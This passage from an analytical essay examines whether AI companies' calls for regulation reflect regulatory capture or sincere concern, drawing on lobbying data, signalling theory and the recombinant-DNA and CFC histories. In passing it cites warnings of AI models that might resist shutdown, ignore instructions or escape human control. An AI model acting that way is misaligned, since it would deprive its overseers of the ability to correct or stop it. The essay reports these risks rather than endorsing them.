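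Cultural capture is harder to define and to prove. The law professor James Kwak developed the idea to explain why American regulators were lenient with banks before the financial crisis of 2008. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, he thought that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people who belong to their own group, who have higher status than they do, or whom they know socially. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that the effect is difficult to prove, since nobody collects data on, for example, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, also admits that cultural capture is hard to distinguish from plain ideology. Later research has not settled on one meaning. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review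 with a sample of 39, found seven descriptions of the idea and ten proposed mechanisms.

David Sacks is an example of why regulatory capture is hard to tell from independent judgment. He invested in technology companies before he advised Trump on AI, and he opposes strict rules. He may have absorbed the outlook of his fellow investors, or he may have considered the arguments for such rules and found them weak. His public statements would probably be the same either way.

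### Too many rules or too few

People who complain of regulatory capture in AI often mean opposite things. In Stigler's classic version, established firms obtain rules that keep rivals out, such as a license that a start-up can't afford. In what the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture, firms weaken or prevent rules. Moss and Carpenter argue that the classic version fits the modern world less and less well, particularly since the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation.

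Most AI policy experts seem to worry more about corrosive capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 about the industry's influence on American policy. Most were concerned that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

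The two kinds of capture need separate evidence, because a fact that supports one may count against the other. A strict licensing law could indicate that incumbents had captured the legislature to keep rivals out, and the absence of such a law that they had captured it to stay unregulated. Treating both outcomes as proof of capture would make the theory impossible to refute.

Lobbying alone is not capture of either kind, because it is only an attempt to influence policy and often fails. It can also help the public, because companies know things that officials don't. In the formal model of *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, an industry group gathers more useful information when it has some chance of swaying the regulator, so a regulator whom nobody can sway is not always best. Capture also differs from the structural power of business, which is the influence firms have without taking any action,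 because governments depend on their investment.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for regulatory capture. By their definition, as given in The Regulatory Review, capture exists when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interest, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture must therefore say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to dispute it. They must also show that policy moved away from it in the industry's direction, and that the industry acted to bring about the change and plausibly caused it.

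Hardly any agency clearly meets this strict standard. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves admit that probably no case satisfies it without controversy, though the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest. The main obstacle is usually that people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews.

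The standard is still useful because much of the usual evidence for capture falls well short of it. Historians of American regulation have often quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek to abolish the federal commission that regulated railroads. Olney thought the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records an interested observer's prediction and doesn't show that the prediction came true. They also criticize the economist Kip Viscusi for arguing that a workplace rule on cotton dust survived because large firms had an interest in keeping out newcomers. The rule could also have survived because of inertia, public support or the many points at which American institutions can block a change.

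The last possibility matters a great deal for AI. Congress passes few major laws on anything, so the absence of a federal AI safety law is not by itself evidence of capture.

Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss use the term "weak capture" for regulation that industry has weakened but that still serves the public better than no regulation would. This is probably the most relevant kind for AI, because a disclosure law is still useful even when the government might have required tests instead.

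### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules that March, and lobbyists for several of the largest technology companies supported the ban. Amodei opposed it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

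Whether preemption harms the public depends on what replaces the state laws. A single national standard could serve the public better than fifty different ones and would be easier for companies to follow, but the budget bill contained no national safety standard. If the public interest lies in preventing catastrophes, the ban would therefore have been a step backward. Its supporters thought faster development mattered more to the public interest, so the first part of the standard for capture is met only for people who put preventing catastrophes first.

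The companies' lobbying was considerable, but the Senate removed the ban, so this was a failed attempt at capture and does not meet the rest of the standard.

The vote also fits poorly with a simple reading of Olson, since some of the richest companies in the world lost by 98 votes. This may be because their opponents had concentrated interests too. State attorneys general were defending their powers, musicians wanted to keep laws against imitations of their voices, and child-safety groups were already well organized. In Peltzman's model, politicians would respond to such a coalition. However, the count exaggerates the defeat. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so some of the 99 senators who voted for removal still wanted preemption.

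Supporters tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as a ban on state regulation, which is an overstatement because a president can't repeal a state law.

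This time the executive branch did shift its policy, from leaving the states alone to working against their laws, which much of the industry wanted. But the effect on the frontier safety laws was modest. California's SB 53 remained in force throughout 2026, and the Illinois Senate passed a stronger bill five months after the order. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws, but Congress had not done so by December. By then the House was trending the other way, with Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act allowing states to keep stricter rules.

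It is also unclear whether the industry caused the order. Companies had lobbied for preemption, and Sacks, who had worked in the industry, supported it within the White House. But Trump already saw AI as vital to competition with China and to the stock market, and he might have signed the same order even if the companies had said nothing. To prove that the industry caused it, we would need evidence of what changed his mind or of what he would otherwise have done.

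Two less famous episodes come closer to meeting the standard. One is New York's RAISE Act, which lost its ban on releasing certain dangerous models after the legislature passed it and before the governor signed it, while technology companies were lobbying against it. The change favored the industry, and the lobbying plausibly caused it. Governor Kathy Hochul also had a respectable reason for the change, because it gave companies the same rules in New York as in California.

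The other episode is the cut in the review period for frontier models, from 90 days in a draft to 30 in the order of June 2026. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, so the result was closer to their request than to the draft. However, the evidence that the industry's objections caused the cut is secondhand. It is also disputable whether the longer period would have served the public better, because a voluntary review that takes 90 days may attract fewer companies than one that takes 30.

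### The European delay

The European Union's postponement of its rules on high-risk AI is easier to judge in one respect, because the purpose of the rules is written into the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues quote the Act's promise of "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights". A 12-to-16-month delay to the duties meant to provide that protection shifts policy away from that purpose, unless the duties would not have worked on the original date.

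Industry asked for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, published a letter calling for a two-year pause. The European Commission rejected the idea but proposed a postponement in November. Industry also had good access to the Commission. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry. Two experts told the same researchers about Cédric O, a former French minister who became involved with Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the Act.

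But the Commission had another reason to wait. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show that they complied, and several national governments had also asked for more time. If the standards had been ready and the Commission had still proposed the delay, the case for capture would be much stronger. However, companies help to write those standards, and one of Wei and colleagues' experts suggested that some might be slowing the work on purpose. If so, the industry could have created the official reason for the delay, but this is one expert's suggestion rather than a finding.

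Most of the companies that signed the July letter use AI rather than build the most powerful models. Frontier developers' own duties stayed on schedule, which would be surprising if those developers were steering the Commission.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Researchers have studied regulatory capture in AI policy by interviewing experts, counting reports of industry tactics, reading testimony and analyzing what companies submit to agencies. None of these methods meets the full standard of proof, but each provides evidence on part of what must be shown.

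Wei and colleagues asked most directly whether American AI policy was captured. Their 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, included people from Congress, universities and think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think that policy was captured at the time, although many worried about the industry's influence. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Only one expert mentioned the flood of material that Wagner described.

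Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Experts said that companies did this by warning of a race with China, hosting workshops on what the main risks were, and publishing safety policies that lawmakers could copy. The interviewers showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. This makes the answers easier to compare but may have prompted some of them. The counts record how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy.

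Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how often such tactics appear in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from the researchers' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the international AI summits of 2023 to 2025 and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

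The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The articles were also hard to code. Two people read each one separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled disagreements by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on.

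The definition is also very broad. The most common mechanisms included disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, such as those on copyright or privacy. But a company can break copyright law without having influenced the people who wrote or enforce it. Another mechanism is a government adopting the industry's arguments, but officials may do so because they find them convincing. The researchers say they did not measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their study is best read as a catalog of tactics, and the number 249 should not be taken as a count of captured decisions.

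*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines whether lawmakers pick up the industry's ideas. Leach analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses and senators both repeatedly expressed three ideas: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were advancing American values. She argues that senators often dropped the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman told them that AI might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet do so, and at the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

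Her evidence shows that senators and executives shared these ideas, but not always where the senators got them. She quotes both Senator Cory Booker, at the first hearing, and Nvidia's chief scientist, who testified at the third, saying that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. Altman asked for a licensing agency at the first hearing, and if the senators had simply absorbed what the industry told them, we might expect them to have created one. They accepted the industry's optimism but ignored its main request. This fits cultural capture better than obedience to lobbyists, though it also fits an ordinary American enthusiasm for technology.

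*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of information capture, using the public written comments that federal agencies usually invite before they make a rule. It analyzes 2,664 comments, which remained from 13,698 on 40 proposals and requests concerning AI after duplicates and very short submissions were removed. Companies' comments contained less evidence than everyone else's, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with expertise. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

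Businesses also didn't stand out for citing their own work. Thirty-eight commenters made 55 percent of all self-citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses. The researchers concluded that comments alone offer little evidence of information capture.

Citations are an imperfect measure of what Wagner had in mind, because a long technical submission without footnotes could still exhaust the official who has to read it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the comments changed anything, and a company with good access to officials has less need to comment publicly. The result rules out one route to capture, or at least makes it look unimportant, but it doesn't cover private meetings or control over unpublished facts.

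### Lobbyists and campaign money

The industry has the means to influence policy on a large scale. Wei and colleagues cite a finding by the advocacy group Public Citizen that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. In 2025, the latest full year of filings, Meta disclosed about \$26 million in federal lobbying on all subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed about \$3 million, which for Anthropic was roughly four times the previous year's amount.

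Campaign money grew even faster. In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote on state laws, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favors a light national framework over separate state rules. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It had raised \$125 million by the end of the year. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave \$20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

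The difference is about six to one, though these figures are for money raised early in the campaign, not money spent by election day in November. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Spending against one such candidate can lead many others to decide that AI regulation isn't worth the risk to their careers. That effect would be hard to detect, since it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. The spending didn't deter the Illinois Senate, which passed its audit bill by a wide margin in the middle of the campaign.

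Large donations are evidence that donors expect to influence policy, but not that they succeeded. Donors may also want stronger regulation rather than weaker, as Anthropic's donation shows.

### Companies that asked for rules and didn't get them

The main difficulty for capture theory remains that some of the most prominent companies asked Congress for binding rules and got none.

One reply is that the industry is divided. Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, while Andreessen Horowitz was funding opponents of strict state laws. Chip makers, cloud providers and start-ups have other interests. One of Wei and colleagues' experts, a congressional staffer, said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. On this account, the rest of the industry outweighed the companies that warn of danger.

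The American system of government makes this reply more convincing than the sums of money do. A bill has to pass a committee, both chambers, usually a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, and the president, and its opponents can stop it at any of these stages. A divided industry with equal money on both sides would therefore usually get no law, which is what one side wants. But this also weakens the case for capture, because a bill that needs so many approvals can fail in the same way without any capture.

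The other reply is that companies ask for rules in public and resist them in private. Wei and colleagues report that many supporters of AI regulation are much less supportive in private. The best-documented examples come from OpenAI. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, the California bill on extreme risks, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Brockman signed OpenAI's appeal of November 2026 after helping to fund Leading the Future. A preference for national rules over state ones could explain all of this except the European lobbying, but a company risks little by supporting strict rules only where they are least likely to pass.

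The claim that companies privately resist the rules they publicly request fits Anthropic less well. Its leaked draft bill was milder than Amodei's public essay, but it still included a power to block dangerous models, and the company has paid for campaigns for stronger rules. OpenAI's record is also mixed, since it testified in favor of the Illinois audit bill. Private resistance explains some of the gap between the rules companies request and the rules they get, but more for some companies than for others.

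AI companies may influence laws more through their own voluntary policies than by resisting regulation outright. Experts told Wei and colleagues that these policies can set the agenda for later laws, and a former congressional staffer suspected that large firms want the law to require what they already do. Several state laws seem to fit this pattern. The leading developers had already begun to write the kind of safety documents that SB 53 requires, and the Illinois audits would hold companies to their own frameworks. Such laws do some good, because companies can no longer quietly abandon their promises. But companies still decide most of what they promise, and legislators who started from the dangers rather than from existing practice might have required more. This is the best argument that AI policy shows weak capture. Even so, the companies may have been sincere in asking for rules, and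 lawmakers may have copied company policies only because there was little else to copy.

Better records would help settle how far companies' public requests differ from their private lobbying. American companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not whether they support or oppose those bills. OpenAI and Meta could therefore file almost identical reports on the FRONTIER Act even if one lobbied for it and the other against it.

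## Why officials discount a warning from the maker of the hazard

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, US Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them". He compared their appeals to a Trojan horse but didn't say what he thought the companies hoped to gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*. He also acknowledged that AI had risks, so the source of the warning seems to have bothered him more than its content. Economists have studied when such suspicion is reasonable.

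### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without losing anything, so it proves little about what the speaker knows. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can still learn from it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In a version of their simplest example adapted to AI, a company knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 1. An official knows only that every value is equally likely, and wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires. The company wants rules 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals.

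The official can't believe exact numbers, because the company would exaggerate if he did, but he can believe a rough message. The company will call the danger mild if it is below 0.3 and serious if it is above. The official will set rules at 0.15 for "mild" and 0.65 for "serious", the middle of each range. A company whose technology has a danger of 0.3 wants rules at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no company gains by sending the wrong message. Once the gap between what the company and the official want reaches 0.25, he learns nothing even from a rough message.

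The direction of the gap also matters. If the company wanted rules 0.1 looser than the official did, it would call the danger serious only above 0.7, and its warning would be much stronger evidence of danger. Critics who think AI companies want to escape regulation therefore have reason to take the warnings more seriously, while those who think the companies want rules that shut out rivals have reason to discount them.

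A costly signal is an act that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not believe what it implies. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) used the example of education. Employers can learn something from a degree even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn one. An audience learns little from an act that is equally hard for believers and unbelievers.

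The numbers in the following example are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a hazard is serious. Companies issue warnings 90 percent of the time when it is serious and 60 percent of the time when it isn't, because warnings are good publicity. After a warning, the official should believe that the hazard is serious with probability

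$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.63} \approx 14\%$$

Now suppose the warning is expensive, for example because the company has to withdraw a product to make it. Companies do this 50 percent of the time when the hazard is serious and 5 percent of the time when it isn't. The official's belief should then rise to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.05}{0.095} \approx 53\%$$

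The expensive warning is more convincing, although companies give it less often, because they are 10 times as likely to give it when the hazard is serious as when it is not. For the cheap warning, the ratio is 1.5.

A 14 percent belief that the hazard is serious can still justify action. Suppose the hazard, if serious, would do \$1 trillion of damage, and a law requiring safety tests would cost \$30 billion and prevent a quarter of the damage, or \$250 billion. The law is worth its cost if the official's belief exceeds 30/250, or 12 percent, so he should oppose it before a warning that costs the companies little and support it afterwards. A ban that cost \$500 billion and prevented all the damage would need a belief above 50 percent. Distrust of the companies is therefore a better argument for a modest measure than for none. If the possible damage were much larger, the testing law would pay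 for itself even at a belief of 10 percent, and it would hardly matter whether the companies were sincere.

### What critics think the companies gain

Some critics regard the warnings as advertising, because a product powerful enough to threaten humanity would presumably also be capable of office work. Experts and analysts told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favor, at a time when both needed fresh capital before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks that talk of extinction also draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. Advertising would explain dramatic claims about what a model can do, but it does not explain well why a developer would ask for the government to have the power to keep its model off the market. The explanation is particularly weak for Anthropic, which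 had already lost nineteen days of sales because of such a power when Amodei asked Congress for one in November.

A more serious allegation is that the companies want to shut out competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle described the pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and they gave politicians a moral argument to use in public. Bootleggers quietly supported the same laws because Sunday bans closed the legal shops for a day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists, implying that the large developers are the bootleggers.

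In remarks quoted by Axios, David Sacks argues that large developers could profit from regulation. He says they can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, "especially when their product is a single model family", while businesses that build many small custom models can't. *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*, a newspaper editorial reprinted in the Times Leader, suggests that regulation could also protect the companies from liability when their systems do damage.

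Sacks is right about fixed costs, but most of the American proposals reduce the problem by exempting small companies. These exemptions can leave out smaller models, which safety advocates have long argued can be dangerous too, especially when users can download them and remove their safeguards. A law that covered those models would bring back the burden on start-ups that Sacks objects to.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf shares some of this worry but doesn't reject regulation. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), he argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Dickinson cites him for three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These are reasons to design a safety law carefully, but they don't show that a particular warning is false. A hazard that changes quickly and that only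 its makers understand may need regulation more than most hazards do.

Companies may also gain by shaping the rules early. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines the industry's safety practices rather than its warnings. It draws on law professor Tim Wu's idea that a technology can reduce the law's burden on a firm, either by putting the firm's conduct outside existing rules or by influencing future ones. Yew and Judge think that safety evaluations can influence future rules.

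Yew and Judge's argument depends on companies describing the same tests in two ways. In their own safety policies, developers present evaluations as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. When legislators propose binding rules, the developers call the science of evaluation immature. Amodei told California in 2024 that the field's "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. The natural remedy for an immature science is more research, much of which the companies fund, and meanwhile their voluntary policies remain the only rules. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, fighting a wildfire with a controlled fire.

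The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other. A test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions and too crude to decide whether the company has broken the law. Yew and Judge also say they aren't claiming the practices are ineffective. But the companies' conduct in 2024 supports their suspicion. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, although it covered only a narrow class of advanced models. The argument fits 2026 less well, because by then Anthropic was asking for mandatory tests.

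### Reasons to take the warnings seriously anyway

People with less to sell give the same warnings. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Two scientists outside the companies, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton had left Google earlier that month so he could speak freely.

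These warnings are not fully independent. Anthropic attracts people who already fear AI, and many of the signatories have read the same arguments. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. Still, the outside warnings make it hard to believe that the companies invented the danger to sell their products. As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines and wondered whether people could control them.

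Warnings can also frighten off customers and investors. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might "resist shutdown". In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the investment analyst Trevor Noren said that investors had "every reason to question" whether Anthropic could keep growing if its models misbehaved. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body dealt with risks, compared with 48 on the business. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks.

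A warning in a document meant to sell shares seems credible because it could deter buyers, but companies also have a legal reason to include one. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, and are much less likely to sue one that exaggerates it, so a page about extinction may be there to protect the company from lawsuits. The finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before an IPO. Legal caution doesn't fully explain the wording, since few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology could end humanity. Still, the warning didn't deter buyers, and the offering raised a record \$81 billion.

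A warning can be true even if the company giving it stands to gain. What bootleggers earn from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales has no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. An official who distrusts a company can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on its honesty.

In 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" as he renamed the government's AI Safety Institute. By May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the administration's mood as "a mild panic". The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, so officials could see for themselves what it could find. The executive order and the export controls followed in June. No comparable demonstration exists for the loss of human control over AI, and on that subject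 officials still depend mostly on what developers and other experts tell them.

### What the companies have given up

Two days after his "Trojan horse" remark, Vance made a different objection. In ANI's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*, he says that people he knows consider Amodei "very earnest" and not interested in regulatory capture. But he told the developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He was asking them to show that they meant their warning by giving up the work they were warning about. He accepted that Amodei was sincere and still did not want to do what Amodei asked, so distrust can't be his only reason for opposing regulation.

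On the same day, the TechRadar column *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company had named a future model it would delay because of its concerns. OpenAI then held back a new model at the end of September after the model did poorly in safety evaluations, and it paused training of its most advanced models. Altman had already announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Townhall's *AI Leaders Call for Regulation of the Industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that "everything happening with safety" made it "an ill-advised moment to go public".

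These decisions probably cost OpenAI a good deal, but a company with no fear of catastrophe might also have made some of them. Businesses don't want to buy an AI agent that ignores its instructions, so a model that fails safety tests may also be a bad product. Stock market investors were nervous, which is an ordinary reason to postpone a listing. The interruption was also short. According to the blogger Zvi, OpenAI had released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by November 19.

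Anthropic's delay to its next model is difficult to check. Amodei said that the first stage of training would start in January instead of November, or later still if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical newsletter, replies that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic moved the date, since the prospectus also mentioned a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But it notes that Anthropic released two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay didn't affect what the company was selling that quarter.

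Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment and security research are exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts. A company that wanted only good publicity could adopt this rule as easily as one that feared the technology.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but this is only weak evidence that investors did not regard the delay as a serious loss. A major index provider was adding the company to its indexes at the end of that day, which forced many funds to buy.

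The decision to withhold Mythos from general release is better evidence. Amodei wrote in October that holding it back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that didn't worry about hackers would have had a strong reason to sell it. Withholding it also annoyed potential customers, and Vance complained that businesses desperate to defend themselves against the model's hacking abilities couldn't get access to it. Anthropic may have had other motives, including fear of lawsuits and the prestige of a product too dangerous to sell. But even if its concern was genuine, the decision is mainly evidence of worry about cyberattacks, and much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic expects AI systems to escape human control.

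thezvi, who wants much stricter rules, accepts that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing at a near-term cost. He adds that it has not always done so, and that at times it had no real choice.

Resigning can involve a more personal sacrifice. Coxon gave up his job and later pledged to donate his equity in Anthropic. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take the equity away, but he didn't know that when he refused. Such a decision is hard to explain unless the employee sincerely believes there is a danger. But a sincere employee can be wrong about the danger, and his sacrifice is not evidence of what the executives who stayed believe.

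These sacrifices are much smaller than the sums Anthropic is committing to expansion. It plans to spend \$518 billion on data centers and chips, according to its prospectus. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was \$16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so the plan makes sense only if the company keeps growing very fast. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It also said that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research needs little of it, but 6 percent is low for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of disaster at one in four.

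A developer's continued spending is weak evidence of whether it believes its own warnings. It may think that AI is dangerous but that rivals will build it anyway, in which case stopping alone would give up its influence without making anyone safer. Amodei holds roughly this view. A company that held it would behave much like one that didn't believe its warnings.

But the contracts weaken one of Amodei's promises. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". An opinion essay in Common Dreams reports that about 80 percent of the \$518 billion is non-cancellable, so Anthropic would have to keep paying for data centers after it stopped training models. The essay calls for public authorities to have the power to order a pause that no such contract could override. The contracts would also make a long voluntary pause very convincing, because a company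 that doubted the danger would be unlikely to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computers it wasn't using.

### Recombinant DNA: scientists who stopped first

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and cause disease. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already put off one such experiment. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to defer two kinds of experiment, one involving antibiotic resistance or toxins and the other involving the DNA of animal viruses. They announced that they would do so themselves, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to write guidelines.

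The signers gave up experiments that could have made their reputations, even though competitors elsewhere might have continued. The pause seems to have held. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

The NIH formed an advisory committee within months of the letter and issued its guidelines in June 1976, just under two years after the letter. The guidelines forbade some experiments and set safety conditions for the rest. They were a level 4 measure for NIH grant holders, who could lose their funding for breaking them, but they were voluntary for private companies.

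In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone, and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research. All the bills failed. Many scientists who had supported the pause lobbied against them, and new evidence suggested that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Kennedy gave up on his bill that September.

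The scientists backed their warning with action, and the government responded quickly, as the theory of costly signals would predict. But responding was also easy for the NIH, which already funded the research and could attach conditions to its grants without waiting for Congress. The scientists' credibility later weakened the case for a new law, because legislators also believed them when they said the danger was smaller than they had feared. The scientists had their own interest in avoiding outside control, and a few soon had a financial interest too. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two months before the guidelines came out.

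### CFCs: a company that changed its mind

In June 1974, two university chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, published a warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then the usual chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The manufacturers dismissed this as unproven. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a threat to health, but it did not have to act while it could dispute the evidence.

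The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, four years after the first warning, despite the industry's objections. The ban was level 5 for one use of the chemicals. It was easier because consumers had already begun to switch to other sprays. Refrigeration and air conditioning were harder to change, and the government did little about them for years.

In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the reduction into a phase-out.

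Historians disagree about DuPont's motives. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasize the profit it could make from substitutes. These cost several times more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. A treaty restricting CFCs would create a market for the substitutes and, unlike a national law, would also bind DuPont's European competitors. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), is skeptical that DuPont had a decisive advantage in substitutes. British scientists had also reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. CFCs provided only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to change sides.

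DuPont's support would have been a poor signal of sincerity, because a company that cared only about profit might have given it too. Governments acted on it anyway. They had evidence from scientists who sold neither CFCs nor their substitutes, and the company's self-interest made a treaty easier to reach. Officials who reject a sensible rule because a company would profit from it may be giving up a useful ally.

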